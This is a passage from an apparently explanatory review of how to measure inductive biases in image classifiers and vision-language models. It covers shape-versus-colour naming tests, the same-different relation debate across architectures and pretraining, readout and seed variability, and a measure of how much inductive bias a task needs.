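In the partial exposure condition, diamonds have both names, so shape can't be the rule. A learner that follows rules should therefore use colour. But the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep, so a learner that compares it with stored examples has no clear answer. The two biases are

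feature bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

example bias = accuracy in zero shot − accuracy in partial exposure

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the second measure on simple models whose behaviour they knew. It was zero for a linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, and high for a model that judges new points by their similarity to training points. Small neural networks had intermediate values.

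They then tested ResNets on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as gender, hair colour and lipstick. For all six pairs of features, networks did no better with partial exposure than in the zero-shot condition, and often did worse. The size of the difference depended on which feature was easier to learn, but some example bias remained after accounting for this.

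In one case, a small network had to tell men from women and was tested on blond men, who are rare in CelebA. After training on non-blond people of both sexes plus blond women, it was right about 60.2% of the time. Without the blond women, but with the same total number of training images, accuracy rose to 75.1%. Including blond women apparently led the network to use blond hair as a cue that someone was a woman, even though a rule that already separated men from women would have worked for them too.

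This seems to conflict with Madan and colleagues' finding that training on more combinations improves performance on new ones. The results probably differ because of which combinations were added. Covering many combinations of category and viewpoint weakens the link between the two, while adding only blond women creates a link between hair colour and gender.

Dasgupta and colleagues argue that this correlation doesn't fully explain the drop, because the drop disappeared when they used a different mixture of images with an equally strong correlation. But their formula for the correlation implies that any such mixture must include some blond men if it has equal numbers of men and women. The network would then have trained on the combination used in the test, so this comparison is weak evidence for a separate example bias.

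### Learning a new category from a prompt

Vision-language models can learn a category from a few examples in a prompt, without changes to their weights. Testing how they do this measures inductive bias in the broad sense.

Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, tested Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude with shape and colour. The team photographed toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours from various angles, so the models could not have seen the pictures in training. They also described the same objects in words, and used three tasks:

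- In the two-category task, a green cube might be a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep". The model then has to name a yellow cube, and "dax" means that it followed shape.
- In the one-category task, the model sees three objects with the same name, shape and colour. It then decides whether the name also applies to an object that matches only in shape or only in colour.
- In the odd-one-out task, most of the objects might be green cubes, with one yellow cube and one green cylinder. Choosing the cylinder means grouping by shape.

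The score was the share of answers based on shape minus the share based on colour. Overall, the models favoured shape, unlike the classifiers tested by Scimeca and colleagues and the video models that kept an object's colour and changed its shape. In both naming tasks, the preference was stronger with photographs than with descriptions. In the odd-one-out task, Gemini again favoured shape more with photographs, but Claude did so more with descriptions. GPT-4o's results resembled Claude's, but the reversal was not statistically significant.

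The models also relied more on shape when a description mentioned it before colour than when colour came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the first property as the more important one, as a listener might when a speaker chooses what to mention. A photograph always shows both properties, so it doesn't indicate which is more important. The word-order effect did not appear for Claude and GPT-4o in the one-category task, because they did not extend the name to any object that matched in only one property.

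These preferences depend on details that should matter little if the models followed a fixed rule. In the odd-one-out task, for example, Gemini relied more on shape when given photographs than when given descriptions if there were four or more objects, but this reversed when there were only three. The researchers found no explanation. Companies have since replaced the models in this study, and newer ones may respond differently. The tests also compared shape with colour, not texture, so they don't show whether a vision-language model would call a cat with elephant skin a cat.

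## When does a result show a model's bias rather than its training data or a flaw in the test?

An error on an unfamiliar image is evidence of a model's bias only if other explanations fail. To rule them out, a tester needs to check that:

- the tester knows what the training data contained;
- the image contains enough information to settle the answer;
- the way of reading out the answer doesn't cause errors of its own;
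- the result holds across training runs that differ only in random choices.

Attributing a bias to one source, such as architecture, also requires holding the other sources fixed. For example, in a long dispute over whether networks can tell "same" from "different", researchers first blamed poor results on the architecture, but others later got much better results by changing the pretraining or, in one case, only the training procedure.

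### The early case against convolutional networks

In the same-different task, a network receives an image of two shapes and classifies them as identical or different. A network that has learned this relation should be able to apply it to any kind of shape.

In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained small convolutional networks on 23 visual puzzles made of simple closed curves. The networks did worse on same-different puzzles than on puzzles about position, such as judging whether the largest shape lies between two others. On the hardest puzzle, no network got clearly above chance after a million training images, while people had needed about six examples.

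The puzzles also looked different from one another, so the team used the same images for both tasks. Each image contained small patterns of black and white squares. The position task was to say whether the patterns were side by side or stacked, and the same-different task was to say whether any two matched. Every run learned the position task immediately. When the images were larger, more than half of the runs on the same-different task stayed at chance, even after 20 million training images.

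Ricci and colleagues concluded that feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction only, memorise arrangements of shapes instead of learning the rule. They suggested that recognising relations requires feedback mechanisms such as attention. Using the same images for both tasks was a good control, but every network was convolutional and trained from scratch by the same procedure, so the experiment couldn't show which of these factors was responsible for the result.

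### An invented example: data, architecture or both?

To separate the effect of training data from that of architecture, an experiment needs at least two architectures, each trained on the same two datasets. The accuracy drops below are invented. Suppose all four networks do equally well on ordinary test images.

| What matters (invented) | Convolutional, narrow data | Convolutional, varied data | Transformer, narrow data | Transformer, varied data |
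|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Architecture | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Interaction | 30 | 28 | 30 | 10 |

If only the data matter, varied data reduce the drop by 20 points for both architectures. If only architecture matters, the transformer's drop is 20 points smaller on both datasets. If the two interact, varied data reduce the transformer's drop by 20 points but the convolutional network's by only 2. An experimenter who used only narrow data would then conclude that architecture makes no difference, while one who used only varied data would find an 18-point difference.

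Comparing an older convolutional network trained on narrow data with a newer transformer trained on varied data would give 30 and 10 in all three cases, so it can't show where the improvement came from.

### Changing the pretraining and the shapes

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on the same 23 puzzles. With 28,000 images per puzzle, it reached high accuracy on all of them, so these puzzles do not require feedback. But the test shapes came from the same program as the training shapes.

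In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) tested similar networks on nine new kinds of shape. They measured AUC, the probability that a network rates a random "same" image as more likely to be "same" than a random "different" one, for which chance is 0.5. The networks scored above 0.9 on familiar kinds of shape, but their best ResNet-50 scored no more than 0.7 on coloured outlines, filled shapes, arrows and bent lines. Puebla and Bowers concluded that the relation was beyond current convolutional networks. Puebla told the magazine Nautilus that such networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves, while Funke advised caution about claiming that they can't learn the concept.

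Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) then varied both architecture and pretraining in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They trained each network on one kind of object and tested it on new objects of that kind and on seven other sets, some of them grey versions of the same objects. The table shows accuracy after training on squiggles (closed curves like those in the early tests) or on coloured, textured shapes. Each score is based on medians of five runs.

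| Network and pretraining | Trained on squiggles: new squiggles | Trained on squiggles: other sets | Trained on coloured shapes: new coloured shapes | Trained on coloured shapes: other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 49.8% | 49.2% | 82.6% | 68.8% |
| Transformer, none | 51.7% | 52.6% | 92.9% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.8% | 58.3% | 94.4% | 71.6% |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 95.4% | 59.3% | 100% | 76.2% |
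| ResNet-50, CLIP | 97.7% | 81.5% | 98.1% | 80.8% |
| Transformer, CLIP | 99.5% | 97.0% | 100% | 77.3% |

After training on squiggles, the transformer's advantage over ResNet-50 on other sets was 1 point with ImageNet pretraining but 15.5 points with CLIP, much like the invented interaction. After training on coloured shapes, ResNet-50 did better than the transformer both without pretraining and with CLIP, so neither architecture was better in general. The ImageNet comparison is also imperfect because the transformer was pretrained on a larger version of the dataset.

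The size of an accuracy drop can mislead. For example, ResNet-50 without pretraining lost only 0.6 points of accuracy from new squiggles to other sets because it was at chance on both.

The choice of training shapes probably matters because squiggles differ only in outline, whereas coloured shapes also let a network compare colours. After training on coloured shapes, a transformer without pretraining answered "same" for 85.6% of pairs that matched in colour but not in shape or texture, compared with 12.3% for one with CLIP pretraining.

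These results confirm the early failures but not that architecture caused them. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 again did poorly on most of Puebla and Bowers's shapes, but the CLIP transformer did almost perfectly on seven of the nine kinds. It is unclear why CLIP did better. Its training captions may have included phrases such as "two of" or "the same", or its images may have been more varied. Testing these explanations would require filtering CLIP's training data, as researchers did to study its success on drawings.

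### Changing only the training procedure

A later study kept both the architecture and the data fixed. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to small convolutional networks like those of Ricci and colleagues and compared ordinary training with meta-learning. Ordinary training looks for weights that give low error on the training examples. Meta-learning looks for starting weights θ that give low error after a small adjustment:

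loss = Σ<sub>t</sub> L<sub>t</sub>(θ − α∇L<sub>t</sub>(θ))

Here t is a kind of shape, L<sub>t</sub> is the error on it, ∇L<sub>t</sub> is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α is the size of the adjustment. The network makes the adjustment using one group of examples, and training then reduces its error on another. This favours features that carry over from one group to the other.

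Across ten runs, ordinary training left the networks near chance on most kinds of shape. With meta-learning, a six-layer network was almost perfect on the kinds it had trained on. When Gupta and colleagues left each kind out of training in turn, accuracy on the omitted kind was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten.

The small networks could therefore represent the relation, but they rarely learned it through ordinary training. Architecture still mattered, because a two-layer network stayed at chance on most kinds of shape even with meta-learning. The test on new kinds of shape was also probably easier than Puebla and Bowers's. In meta-learning, the network trains on 4 to 10 labelled examples before answering, so it apparently got a little training on the new shapes.

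### Does the image settle the answer?

Some images don't contain enough information to determine the answer. For example, a square looks the same after a 90° turn. Other images contain enough information, but the training examples don't make clear what the question means. In Puebla and Bowers's bent-line images, for example, the two shapes in a "different" pair are mirror images, and the CLIP transformer called every such pair "same".

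Those answers are wrong under the experimenters' rule but right under a rule that ignores reflection, and training on squiggles may not have distinguished the two rules. The errors are therefore evidence of a bias, but not evidence that the network failed to learn the relation. Pretraining on flipped copies of images could have caused the bias. The set also consists of one shape, scaled and flipped, so a single mistake could affect every image.

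Careful test design can prevent some ambiguities. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) tests whether vision-language models recognise the same object in a second image, keeping objects fully visible and avoiding changes too small to notice.

### Does the readout hide what the model can do?

A network may have the right information but score poorly because its threshold for classifying a pair as "same" is in the wrong place. After training on handwritten characters, Tartaglini and colleagues' CLIP transformer classified only 55.3% of squiggle images correctly, but its AUC was 0.93, which means it usually rated "same" pairs above "different" ones. A tester who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it had learned almost nothing that applied to squiggles.

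A linear probe can also miss an ability. When researchers froze the CLIP transformer and trained only a probe on squiggles, accuracy averaged 53.2% on three other kinds of object. Retraining the whole network raised it to 97.8%. Because retraining changes the network, the higher accuracy shows what the network could learn rather than what it already represented.

*From Perception to Integration*, a 2026 study of vision-language models, combines evidence from direct answers, linear readouts, and interventions that test whether changing a model's internal state changes its answer. The interventions help because a linear readout may find information that the model never uses.

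The wording of a prompt can matter as much. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models two example scenes that shared a pattern, such as small-large-small, and gave the scenes a made-up name. The models then had to choose whether the name applied to new objects in the same pattern or familiar objects in a different one. Neither answer is wrong, so the score measures a preference.

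GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the shared pattern every time. When answering directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 43% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 32%, but these rates rose to 100% and 83% when the models were asked to think step by step. Their direct answers therefore don't show a fixed preference.

Some models favour the answer "A" whatever the pictures show. Minegishi and colleagues therefore ran every trial with the two options in both orders, so that this bias would not look like a preference for patterns or objects. A score of 50% is still ambiguous, because a model that always answers "A" would also score 50%.

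### Would another training run give the same result?

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the images. They also fine-tuned one Big Transfer (BiT) model, pretrained on 300 million images, on ImageNet 30 separate times. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across runs.

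| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated images | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Images with altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Changing the random seed hardly affected ImageNet scores but had a much larger effect on scores for pixelated images. If the pixelated-image scores are roughly normally distributed, more than a third of pairs of ResNet-50 runs would differ by at least 3 points. A 3-point difference between two architectures, each trained once, would therefore be weak evidence that the architectures themselves differ. On ObjectNet the spread across seeds was only 0.2 points, so seeds can't explain the drop of 40 points or more seen in earlier networks.

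Models with similar scores can still give different answers. On average, two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. Some of this increase is unsurprising, because the networks misclassified most ObjectNet images and there were many possible wrong labels. The BiT results probably understate the effect of chance, since all 30 runs started from the same pretrained weights.

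D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by misleading training data. If the data favor a shortcut, nearly every training run should learn it. If the runs differ widely, the data and training procedure don't determine which solution the model learns, and no single run represents the learner's bias. The diffusion models that drew arrows at new angles varied in this way. So did Tartaglini and colleagues' best network, which did much worse in one of its five runs, though the median doesn't show this.

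### Making a fair comparison with people

Funke and colleagues advise researchers to isolate the property they want to compare, match the conditions for people and machines, and test whether a finding holds in other settings. They also caution against assuming that a mechanism is necessary because it works, or that a machine that succeeds at a task solves it as people do.

One of their experiments shows why that last assumption is risky. People and a ResNet-50 had to decide whether an image contained a closed outline, which people are thought to judge by following the line around. People were right 88.4% of the time and the network 99.95%. But ResNet-50's accuracy fell to near chance when the lines had a different colour or width. Another network, which could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, still scored close to 90%. It often recognised open outlines by short line ends, which the distracting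 lines lacked. ResNet-50 apparently used something else, because it still did well when the distracting lines were short too.

The choice of images can also create a difference between people and models. In a 2016 study, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise them. At the last step, people's accuracy fell by 71 percentage points, while the models' fell by only 14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the models lack. When Funke and colleagues chose the crops using a network's responses instead of people's, the network's probability for the correct label fell by 99 percentage points. The original study had used images at the limit of human recognition rather than the network's.

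Past experience is even harder to match. People who learn a same-different puzzle from six examples have compared objects all their lives, so their speed doesn't show that the human visual system would learn faster from scratch. Raising chicks and training networks in matching surroundings reduces this problem, but those studies then tested the chicks and networks differently.

### How much bias does a task need?

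Some tasks require more inductive bias than others because many rules fit the training data but few generalise. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, define a task's inductive bias complexity as

I = −log P(e(θ, p) ≤ ε | e(θ, q) = 0)

Here θ is a randomly chosen hypothesis (a possible rule), e is its error, q is the training distribution, p is the test distribution and ε is the largest acceptable test error. The probability is the share of hypotheses that generalise among those that fit the training data perfectly.

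In the circles-and-squares example, 64 rules fit the two labelled kinds of picture, and only one of them (a share of 1/64) labels the other six kinds correctly. The task therefore needs log<sub>2</sub> 64 = 6 bits of inductive bias. If two more kinds were labelled, 16 rules would remain and the task would need 4 bits. If instead one mistake were allowed on the original six kinds, 7 of the 64 rules would be acceptable and the task would need about 3.2 bits.

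The definition assumes that all hypotheses are equally likely beforehand and that the correct one is among them. Real tasks have too many hypotheses to count, so Boopathy and colleagues derive an upper limit, which rises with the distance between the training and test distributions. The derivation requires the error and the hypotheses' outputs to change smoothly. To calculate figures, they also assume that each class of images lies on its own sphere, that hypotheses can't vary too rapidly from one image to the next, and that the training images are a random sample from the test distribution. The published figures therefore describe tests without a shift between training and test distributions, although the method could allow for one.

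ImageNet needs an estimated 10<sup>41</sup> bits of inductive bias. Learning to classify 20 handwritten characters from one example of each needs about 10<sup>145</sup>, although the images are much simpler. The estimates grow exponentially with the number of ways the input can vary, but much more slowly with the amount of detail in each. If this is right, varying several generative parameters together needs far more bias than testing one parameter in finer steps.

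The exact numbers mean little because they depend heavily on which hypotheses are allowed, and Boopathy and colleagues don't claim precision. They also estimate how much bias particular models supply: 2.362 × 10<sup>41</sup> bits for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 2.449 × 10<sup>41</sup> for a BiT model. But they calculate these figures from test accuracy, so BiT's figure includes whatever the model learned in pretraining and doesn't separate out how much of BiT's advantage comes from architecture.
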